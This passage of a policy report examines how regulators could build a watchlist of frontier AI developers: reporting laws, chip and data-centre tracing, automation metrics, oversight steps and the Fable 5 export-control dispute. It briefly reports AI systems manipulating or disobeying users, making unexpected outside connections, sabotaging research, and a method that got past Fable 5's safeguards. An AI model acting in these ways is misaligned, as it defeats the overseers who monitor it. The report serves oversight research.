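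Summaries of risk from internal use arrive even more slowly. Under the guidance that National Law Review describes, DIGIT might not learn of an event in early January until the end of April. The acts call for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, without specifying what the assessment should measure. A developer could comply without revealing which unreleased models its staff use or how much compute those models use. New York may be able to close this gap, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state's rulemaking authority as broad. New York's officials may also share the summaries with other government bodies. California's act expressly allows officials to share incident and whistleblower reports, but does not mention the summaries.

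It is unclear how reliable any of this will be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason to be accurate about what they choose to mention. The independent audits that Illinois requires from 2028 should help more.

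The EU's notification is the only report in the table that concerns compute, but it covers one model at a time and goes to the European Commission. American regulators learn of it only if the Commission tells them or publishes its list.

### Accounts, chips and cloud customers

Company accounts are the most reliable outside source on developers' finances because auditors check them, but their coverage is poor. Privately held laboratories in the United States publish no accounts, and companies like Google don't report their frontier laboratory's finances separately. Accounts also arrive late, and Z.ai's published figures were about a year old when it released GLM-5.2. A regulator with the power to request figures could get much better data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, and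 that separating compute from labour costs is straightforward accounting.

Chip sales cover private and public companies alike. The supply chain is easy to monitor because so few firms are in it. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, three make the fast memory they need, and one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to show how far outsiders can follow the chips after that:

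| Frontier AI chips worldwide | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, without a named owner | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them small known companies | 3.4 million | 17% |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has located | about 3 million | 15% |

The first three groups below the total add up to all the chips, apart from rounding. The last row overlaps with them because it counts chips by location, not by owner. The 15 per cent figure is what one research group, Epoch, found by searching public sources for large facilities only, and a government that tried harder would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the untraced remainder also has an identifiable owner, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

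Chip ownership data help regulators work out which companies could train a frontier model, but show little about which ones are doing so, because the owner may not be the user. Cloud companies own chips to rent them out, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The same chip can train a new model, then answer customers' questions, then run a bank's fraud checks, all without changing owners. Sales records also don't show whether a chip is running or still in a warehouse waiting for electricity.

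Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many and for how long. A law could make them verify their customers and report very large bookings. Chan, Padarath and colleagues observe that pretraining takes months of planning and dedicated hardware, so a report at the time of booking would reach the regulator well before the run began. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements, and only two included customer checks. The checks would miss developers that own their chips, as Google does, and a customer could try to split its booking among several clouds. Customer checks would be most useful for spotting a well-funded laboratory with no product.

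### Satellite images, permits and power

Epoch AI finds data centres by collecting candidates from public sources and confirming the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Permits can be an early sign, since a company needs them before it builds. Satellite images show the cooling equipment, the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse.

The method works well for large sites. A facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws around 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building that small stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test that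 Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and they acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this one analysis.

Whether that limit matters depends on what the regulator is looking for. Suppose each chip does 10^15 operations per second and is busy 40 per cent of the time:

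| Chips at one site | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP (US states) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years |

It is therefore impractical to pass the American threshold at a site that satellites cannot pick out, but a developer could pass the EU's there in a month or two. Small sites are also large enough for research into better methods, much of which needs only a handful of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get harder because developers are learning to train across several sites and to get the same capability from less compute.

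Similarly, an electricity record showing a load of 10 megawatts narrows the search but does not identify an AI developer. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines.

All this assumes that nobody is deliberately hiding data centres. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. But they are concerned with states that might cheat on a treaty. A company that needs investors, customers and a grid connection has less opportunity to hide a data centre, and its own government can send an inspector. For a watchlist, it will usually be harder to learn what a known data centre is doing than to find an unknown one.

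### Job postings and other public traces

Job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles are cheap to collect and only weeks out of date. They show roughly how many researchers a developer has, which teams are growing and which senior people have left. They show much less about how far AI has automated the research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that staff become more valuable while some tasks still need a human. Headcount could therefore stay high, or even rise, until automation is almost complete.

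Open-source intelligence, the systematic collection of publicly available information, can go further. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 observable traces of AI systems operating outside human control. They rated five as highly feasible to collect:

- conversations that users have shared in which a model manipulates or disobeys them
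- output that is far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs
- procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings
- activity in public code repositories, including leaked access keys
- reports in public databases of AI incidents

These traces concern the behaviour of AI systems, so a watchlist of developers would need to use them differently. Repeatedly leaked keys suggest that a developer's security is careless. Shared conversations and incident databases are harder to interpret, since a company with a billion users will attract more complaints than one with a million, however careful it is.

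Companies keep many of the most informative traces in-house, including telemetry (the automatic record of what a model does as it runs) and internal logs of requests to the model. Bollinger and colleagues rated unexpected outside connections by an AI system as hard for outsiders to detect, but easy for an authority with access to the data. A month after they published, OpenAI's agents made such connections. Cloud providers can also see some of this traffic, but they are not the organisations that monitor AI for safety.

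### Whistleblowers

To tell whether managers were careless or accepted a danger knowingly, a regulator has to learn what they knew when they made the decision. Only employees can provide this information. But regulators cannot control when a whistleblower comes forward, and each whistleblower's report reflects what one person saw.

California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal,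 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

An engineer who schedules training runs and notices one missing from the company's plans would probably fall outside this definition. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting a violation, but keeping a roadmap vague or misleading may not be one. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

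### Activity inside the company

Even with every source described so far, a regulator might not know how a developer divides its compute, which unreleased models its staff use, or how much of its research is done by AI systems.

These facts matter because AI R&D automation could change how quickly a developer becomes dangerous. AI systems that do research help build better AI systems, which then do better research. If this loop overcomes obstacles such as shortages of compute and data, years of progress might take months. Chan, Winter and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion and, based on preliminary evidence, think it is possible but far from certain. Automation may also weaken supervision, because staff who no longer do the work lose the practice they need to spot mistakes. Developers use the relevant models internally first, so much of this could happen before outsiders can test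 the models.

According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, current reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what to report. They want governments to consider standardised reports on how a company splits its research budget between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, and how the company decides to widen the use of an internal model. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, as nuclear and banking regulators do.

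Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In 2021, Clark and Jess Whittlestone proposed that governments monitor only what was publicly or commercially available. Clark now supports reports from inside companies, which indicates how far the important evidence has moved out of public view since then.

### Fourteen measures of research automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics and rate how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

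| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| AI compared with people and mixed teams on research tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Share of staged sabotage that the company's monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
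| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Incidents in which AI subverted real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
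| How compute is divided among activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Four of the 14 are highly feasible. Two of these are tests, which show what AI could do for a company rather than what it does, and many companies already publish them. A staff survey is cheap but subjective, as people may misjudge how much time a tool saves them. That leaves compute as a share of research spending, which a company can calculate from its existing books:

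capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 75 per cent. A year later, compute spending has doubled to $6 billion and other spending is unchanged, so the share is 86 per cent. The increase could mean that AI systems now do work that people used to do, or that the company ran a bigger training run. Knowing how the company divided its compute between training and internal use would help distinguish between these explanations. If most of the extra $3 billion went on running models inside the company, automation is more likely.

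How a company divides its compute is also among its most sensitive information, because rivals could infer its strategy from it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend that governments collect this information in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. They suggest the same for capital share, AI's role in important decisions, and subversion incidents. Outsiders can attempt rough estimates of compute use and headcount.

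Most of these measures record automation that has already happened, so a regulator might see the trend only when there is little time left to respond. They could also mislead once AI does everything except choose the direction of research, because automating that last task might speed up progress enormously while barely changing any of the measurements. Companies could also understate automation for fear of government intervention. This would be harder if an outside organisation ran the staff surveys with standard questions.

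### What companies disclose voluntarily

According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, Anthropic has publicly reported that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

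These numbers are useful to a regulator because they show a fast trend and prove that a developer can collect such data. They also show why one measure is not enough, since AI was writing most of the company's code while people were still closely involved in most of its research. However, the share of code written by AI does not measure how much that code matters, and "high-level" supervision could mean different things at different companies.

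Comparing companies is harder. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote that, according to Alphabet, AI generated half of Google's new code. That figure may not be comparable with Anthropic's 80 per cent, because it is older and the two companies may count AI-written code differently. Chan, Winter and colleagues quote a statement from OpenAI that gives no percentage but describes AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, with agents helping to train, evaluate and secure future models. All three companies could legally stop reporting or switch to a more flattering measure.

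### Which indicators have data

| Indicator | Best available source | Delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU notifications, outside estimates | Two weeks in the EU, often months elsewhere | No American report asks for it |
| Total compute used | Chip sales, power data, cloud contracts | Months, or none with cloud reporting | Ownership does not show use |
| Research spending and revenue | Published accounts | Months to a year | Private companies and divisions of larger ones |
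| Measured capability | Outside tests | Usually after release | Unreleased models |
| Users | Companies' own counts | Up to six months in the EU | Internal use and downloaded copies |
| Refusal of outside testing | The regulator's own requests | None | No public record of refusals |
| Missing or late safety reports | Developers' websites | None | Redactions, and practice that differs from the text |
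| Incidents | State reports, public databases | 72 hours to 15 days after discovery | Narrow definitions and undetected incidents |
| Retaliation and staff departures | Whistleblowers, former staff, LinkedIn | Unpredictable | Fear and non-disclosure agreements |
| Division of compute, internal models, research automation | Voluntary figures | Whenever the company chooses | No common definitions and no checks |

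A regulator could start a watchlist now with the indicators of scale and the simpler signs of conduct. It could not yet compare developers fairly on research automation, because only some of them publish figures.

### Should missing data count against a developer?

If missing data have no effect on a developer's assessment, developers have a reason to withhold them. The US Treasury gives no benefit of the doubt to economies that withhold currency data. Applying the same principle to AI developers would discourage secrecy, but it could also penalize a developer that doesn't have a figure or doesn't know that anyone wants it.

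In the invented industry of 40 developers, ten need scrutiny, and the regulator lists any developer that meets three of five criteria. Suppose each value has a 30 per cent chance of being missing, regardless of the developer.

| Treatment of missing values | Listed, of those that need scrutiny | Listed, of those that do not | Expected listings: correct and mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values missing | 84% | 1% | 8.4 and 0.3 |
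| Missing counts as criterion not met | 48% | 0.3% | 4.8 and 0.1 |
| Missing counts as criterion met | 93% | 27% | 9.3 and 8.0 |

Regulators who ignore missing data miss half of the developers that need scrutiny. If they count every gap in the data against the developer, they find nearly all of them, but almost half of the developers on the resulting watchlist are there by mistake.

The result changes if risky developers withhold more than others. Suppose values are missing 50 per cent of the time for developers that need scrutiny and 10 per cent for the rest. A regulator that counts missing values against developers would then list 97 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, or about 9.7 correct listings and 1.5 mistaken ones. Silence becomes useful evidence once the innocent reasons for it are removed. A regulator can remove many of them by asking a specific question, accepting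 the answer in confidence, and allowing enough time for a small company to reply.

How a regulator treats missing data should depend on why the data are missing. If the law requires a report and the developer has not filed it, the regulator can fairly count the criterion as met. If the developer has a figure but declines a formal request to share it, the regulator can estimate it and use the upper end of the plausible range, as Mehta does with a model's autonomy and reach. The developer can correct the estimate at any time by supplying the real number. This approach would also cover redactions. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they keep the full text for five years, but it gives officials no express right to read that text. A regulator could ask to see it and draw conclusions from a refusal.

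Some developers do not answer a regulator's questions because another country's law forbids it or because they have no legal duty to a foreign regulator. Z.ai, for example, has no such duty to California unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. In these cases, the regulator would do better to rely on outside estimates and tests of released models than to assume the worst, which would fill the watchlist with companies listed only because they are foreign.

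When nobody has collected the data, as with most of the 14 automation metrics, developers have nothing to withhold. The regulator could leave the indicator out for a year, publish a definition, and tell developers when the indicator will start to count. Developers that begin looking for subversion incidents will find some, so the regulator should also promise to ignore the totals from each developer's first year of counting. Otherwise, the first developer to build a good monitoring system would be put on the watchlist before the others because it had found more incidents.

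## What listing leads to and how it could be misused

A watchlist has no effect until officials do something about the developers on it. Their responses could range from sending a letter with questions to stopping a company from releasing a model. The indicators that put a developer on the list justify only mild responses, so a regulator needs better evidence to go further. Developers also need protection from officials who make mistakes or hold grudges.

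### Six steps from questions to restrictions

| Step | What it involves | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Letters, meetings and requests for figures | The developer meets the listing rule |
| More frequent reports | Regular filings and prompt notice of changes | A risk that could grow between reviews |
| Independent audit | Outside experts check the developer's claims against its records | An incident, a whistleblower's report, or answers that do not add up |
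| Evaluators inside the company | Outsiders work there with access like an employee's | A serious failing that an audit has found, or false answers |
| Testing before release | The developer hands over a model and waits for the results | Signs that the next model may have a dangerous capability |
| Restrictions | Officials stop a training run, internal use or a release | Strong evidence of severe harm, which a court has reviewed |

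The steps in this sequence come from separate plans for regulating all large developers. This report adapts them for a watchlist by matching them to levels of evidence, and nobody has proposed this exact sequence for that purpose.

The most detailed plan for reporting is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53. It would require developers to file quarterly figures on how far AI has automated their research, and to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. ARI based the plan on the reports that American public companies must give investors. Developers would have to state what share of their compute runs autonomous work, and how much of the output from that work a person checks. Suppose staff review 500 of the 10,000 code changes that AI systems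 make each week, or 5 per cent. If the systems start making 40,000 changes a week and staff still review 500, the share drops to just over 1 per cent. The regulator could see from the filings that supervision had weakened, even though the company had not changed any policy.

Audits go deeper because someone outside the company checks the figures. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels, according to how much the auditors take on trust. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors receive more confidential information and assess the whole company. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out such an audit. Audits today are therefore much better at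 finding carelessness than at catching a company determined to evade oversight.

Placing evaluators inside the company might make evasion harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a federal law that would require this. The evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The same article reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. No outsider could have worked that out from public documents. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi writes that the companies that promised employee-like access have not fully provided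 it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei would also make testing mandatory. A government agency or a tester it approves would examine models, and the authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use through a clearly defined procedure, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait itself. Some critics want stricter measures, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that two members of Congress have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

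ARI sets out the clearest rules for restrictions. Senior officials in named posts could halt development, internal use or a release immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed time limit. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

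If a law imposed all these measures on every large developer, a watchlist would add less. It could still help officials decide which developers to examine first and how often. It could also include developers outside ARI's plan, which covers only those that have started a training run of 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

### How much evidence each step needs

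Suppose a measure costs a harmless developer an amount C, and prevents harm worth B if the developer is risky. If p is the probability that the developer is risky, the measure is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

p > C / (B + C)

Some invented figures show how the required probability can rise:

| Measure | Cost to a harmless developer | Harm prevented if the developer is risky | Probability needed |
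|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with questions | $0.1 million | $0.9 million | 10% |
| Independent audit | $4 million | $16 million | 20% |
| One-month delay to a release | $300 million | $200 million | 60% |

In the earlier Bayesian example, a developer that refused outside testing had a 25 per cent chance of being risky. That would be enough for an audit here. A second independent sign raised the chance to 50 per cent, which would still not justify delaying a release.

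The formula requires a much lower probability when the possible harm is a catastrophe. If a month's delay would prevent $100 billion of damage, the probability needed falls to 0.3 per cent, and officials could stop almost any frontier developer at any time. The case for demanding more evidence must therefore rest partly on distrust of the estimates. Nobody can measure p or B well, and an official who wants to stop a company can easily exaggerate both. There is also usually time to improve the estimate, since a letter or an audit may clear the developer or confirm the suspicion before anyone considers a restriction. When there is no time, ARI's emergency order would let officials act before anyone had tested their evidence, but they would have to go to court within 72 hours to keep the order in force.

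### Who decides under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 creates an official class of "covered frontier models" and gives developers very little say in which models qualify. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), assigns the determination to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, among others. The wording leaves open whether the director only sets the threshold or also applies it to each model.

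The test is a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities. Agencies had 60 days to develop it, and they share the results with developers "as appropriate". If the test were published, developers could train a model to do badly on it, and attackers might learn something from it. But keeping it secret prevents developers from working out in advance where their models stand. The order partly makes up for this by letting developers ask the government about models they are still building.

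The order provides no appeal. It does not require the government to give reasons or hear the developer's reply, and it does not specify how a model might leave the class. It also includes a clause, standard in executive orders, stating that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, though a company could still sue under other laws.

These omissions would matter little if the consequences of listing stayed as mild as they are under the order. Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns instead that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

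### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power against Anthropic. The company had released two versions of a single model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block those abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

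The administration says that Anthropic dismissed a serious warning. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of talks. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes one official blaming the company's "recklessness" and reports that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for the new executive order.

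Anthropic's account is very different. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The letter that arrived that evening gave no specific details either, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

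The two sides also disagree about how serious the flaw was. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could also produce it, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5. Both companies had commercial interests in the matter, and neither the government nor Amazon has published the evidence.

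The government restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. The company promised to give the government early access to future models and to report serious flaws quickly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale.

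Some observers suspected retaliation. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The controls also applied to only one company, although Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy had told the Treasury Secretary he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading laboratory's models.

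There are innocent explanations as well. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and an official said no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. Anthropic itself had described the first Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the government had simply taken the company at its word. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser critical of the administration's treatment of Anthropic, said he could not tell whether the administration was acting out of hostility or excessive caution.

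The government's motive is as hard to infer from its conduct as a developer's intent is, but its procedure is easier to judge and was poor on any account of the facts. Officials had published no criterion that Fable 5 had failed, and their letter contained no specific claim for Anthropic to answer. The effects also spread to other companies. OpenAI limited the initial release of three GPT-5.6 models after talking to officials, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Nolan reports that an official said any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. The executive order disclaims such a requirement, so the government would have to impose it under other powers, such as export controls.

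### Protection against political retaliation

A hostile government could misuse a watchlist in the same way, especially if officials have discretion to add developers that the listing rule misses. Published criteria make this harder, because anyone can check whether similar companies received the same treatment. Anthropic argued in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but without a published criterion it could not show that the government had applied its own rule unequally. However, developers can adjust their behaviour to stay just outside published criteria. A regulator could limit this by publishing the method and the threshold but keeping the test questions secret. An outside expert with a security clearance could then repeat the test if a developer disputed the result.

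When officials use their discretion, they should have to give the developer written reasons. Writing these takes staff time, and some are dangerous to publish because they describe a security flaw or could identify a whistleblower. Officials can give those reasons to the developer in confidence.

Courts can provide a further check. A federal judge blocked parts of the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in March, the month it took effect, though the government appealed. But the export controls lasted only 18 days, and many lawsuits take longer than that to reach a first hearing. Under ARI's rules, the government would have had until the evening of Monday 15 June to ask a court for an extension. It would then have had to produce evidence of severe harm, and Anthropic could have presented its tests of other models.

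Such speed would require judges to assess technical and sometimes classified evidence within days, and a dangerous model might return to the market because officials could not prepare their case over a weekend. A company that objects only to being listed can wait for an ordinary court case, since answering questions in the meantime does it little harm.

### Stigma without proof

Investors and customers may treat a listed developer as guilty, as foreign banks sometimes do with countries on the FATF's grey list. Whoever publishes the list can easily state that listing is not a finding of wrongdoing, but many people will ignore the statement.

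A right to reply before the listing takes effect would do more. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors in audits without being able to influence the conclusions. A regulator could similarly send a developer its draft reasons for listing it and allow 14 days for a reply. This would be particularly useful when the only reason is missing data, because the developer could avoid being listed by sending the figures.

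A developer could release a model or begin a training run during the 14-day delay. If either is imminent, the regulator should be able to list the developer at once and hear its reply afterwards.

### Capture by large developers

The biggest companies could also shape the criteria to suit themselves. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar argument about Amodei's proposals. It argues that costly rules would stifle new companies, and questions whether the evaluators are independent. It notes that METR receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm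 Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

The concern about evaluators is reasonable even if they are all honest. ARI would have developers pay audit fees into a regulator-run fund and would limit how much of an auditor's revenue could come from any one developer. It would also rotate auditors and restrict staff from moving between them and the companies they examine. These rules would shrink an already small pool of experts, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

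A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, gives critics a chance to remove rules that have come to serve incumbents. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years, following a review by Congress's auditors. Nine years is far too long for the listing criteria, which could expire every two years instead. But large companies can lobby at every renewal, and a deadlocked legislature might let a useful watchlist lapse.

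### The burden on small developers

Suppose again that being on the list costs a developer $200,000 a month in staff time spent dealing with the regulator, or $2.4 million a year. That would be about half a per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but over 4 per cent for Z.ai at the rate it was earning in early 2025.

High thresholds remove this burden for most newcomers. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such thresholds weaken the claim that these rules would stifle start-ups. But they also exempt small companies with capable models and poor safety records, and monitoring those companies is among the best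 reasons to have a watchlist.

A regulator could instead list small developers but limit what it asks of them. For instance, it could cap the staff hours it may demand each year, test their public models itself, and pay for any audit. Taxpayers would bear part of the cost, and the regulator would know less about small developers than about large ones. If it found a specific danger, it would need the power to lift the cap.

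### Work that moves abroad or out of sight

Developers might respond to scrutiny by moving to another country, but they have less reason to do so if the rules depend on where a model is operated. New York's rules, for example, cover models operated in the state. The dispute in June suggested that customers may be quicker to leave than developers. After Fable 5 became unavailable, politicians in France and Britain said their countries depended too heavily on American AI, and some called for systems that no foreign government could switch off. If those efforts succeed, more frontier models will come from developers that American regulators cannot question.

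Developers are more likely to stay where they are and disclose less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the export controls could discourage laboratories from being open with the government. A company that expects officials to use its test results against it may run fewer tests, or keep a model for internal use to avoid attention. ARI applies the same safety standards to internal use as to public releases.

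Developers could disclose problems more safely if there were limits on how officials may use the data. ARI proposes that no developer be penalised solely for a truthful disclosure, and would protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith. A watchlist law could also bar the regulator from sharing its files with officials who award government contracts or handle unrelated disputes. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have reported a weakness without worrying that the Pentagon would cite it in their contract dispute.

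The regulator might then be unable to tell another agency about misconduct that the agency could punish. An exception for imminent danger and serious crimes would reduce that problem, but a broad exception would bring back the original fear. Sensitive files about every frontier developer would also attract spies. The Congressional Research Service raises the same risk about the data that federal agencies will gather under the executive order.

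### Should the list be public?

A public list would let journalists, courts and rival companies see whether the regulator was treating developers alike. It would also warn customers and might encourage employees to come forward. Its main drawback is stigma, which is more serious when the evidence is weak.

Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, keeps a list of problem banks. It publishes their number and total assets every quarter but not their names, because frightened depositors could bring down a bank that might have recovered. Withholding the names works because the United States has thousands of banks. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so announcing that four were on the list would lead people to guess which ones.

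A confidential list might not stay confidential. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and a company with public shareholders may have to disclose a regulator's decision if it is important enough to investors. Officials who know what is on a secret list could also use that knowledge to profit from trading shares, or leak a name to damage a company. A secret list is also easier to abuse for political ends, because a company singled out unfairly would not know how the regulator had treated its rivals.

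The best compromise is probably to publish the criteria and the number of listed developers, and to tell each listed company privately why it is on the list. A court or an independent inspector should be able to see and compare all the files. The regulator could publish the names after a year, or sooner if it imposed a formal restriction. Until then, outsiders would have to trust the inspector. Safety frameworks should be public in any case. ARI combines a public catalogue of frameworks with confidential filings on research automation, from which it would release only some summaries and industry totals.

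### How the rules for large financial firms kept changing

The history of American financial regulation shows that safeguards are of limited use if each new administration can rewrite them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators under the Treasury Secretary. The council can designate a nonbank financial company for Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure could threaten the country's financial stability. The act gives companies most of the protections missing from Executive Order 14409, including notice, a hearing, written reasons, a yearly review and the right to go to court.

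The council designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, partly because the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely the company was to get into trouble. The judge also faulted the council for ignoring what designation would cost MetLife. The council released GE Capital the same year, after the company sold most of its lending business, and released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

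In 2019 the council changed its guidance to say that it would first try to deal with risky activities across the whole industry, and would designate a single company only after comparing costs with benefits and estimating how likely the company was to fail. In 2023, under another administration, the council dropped all three requirements, although the act's standard for designation had not changed.

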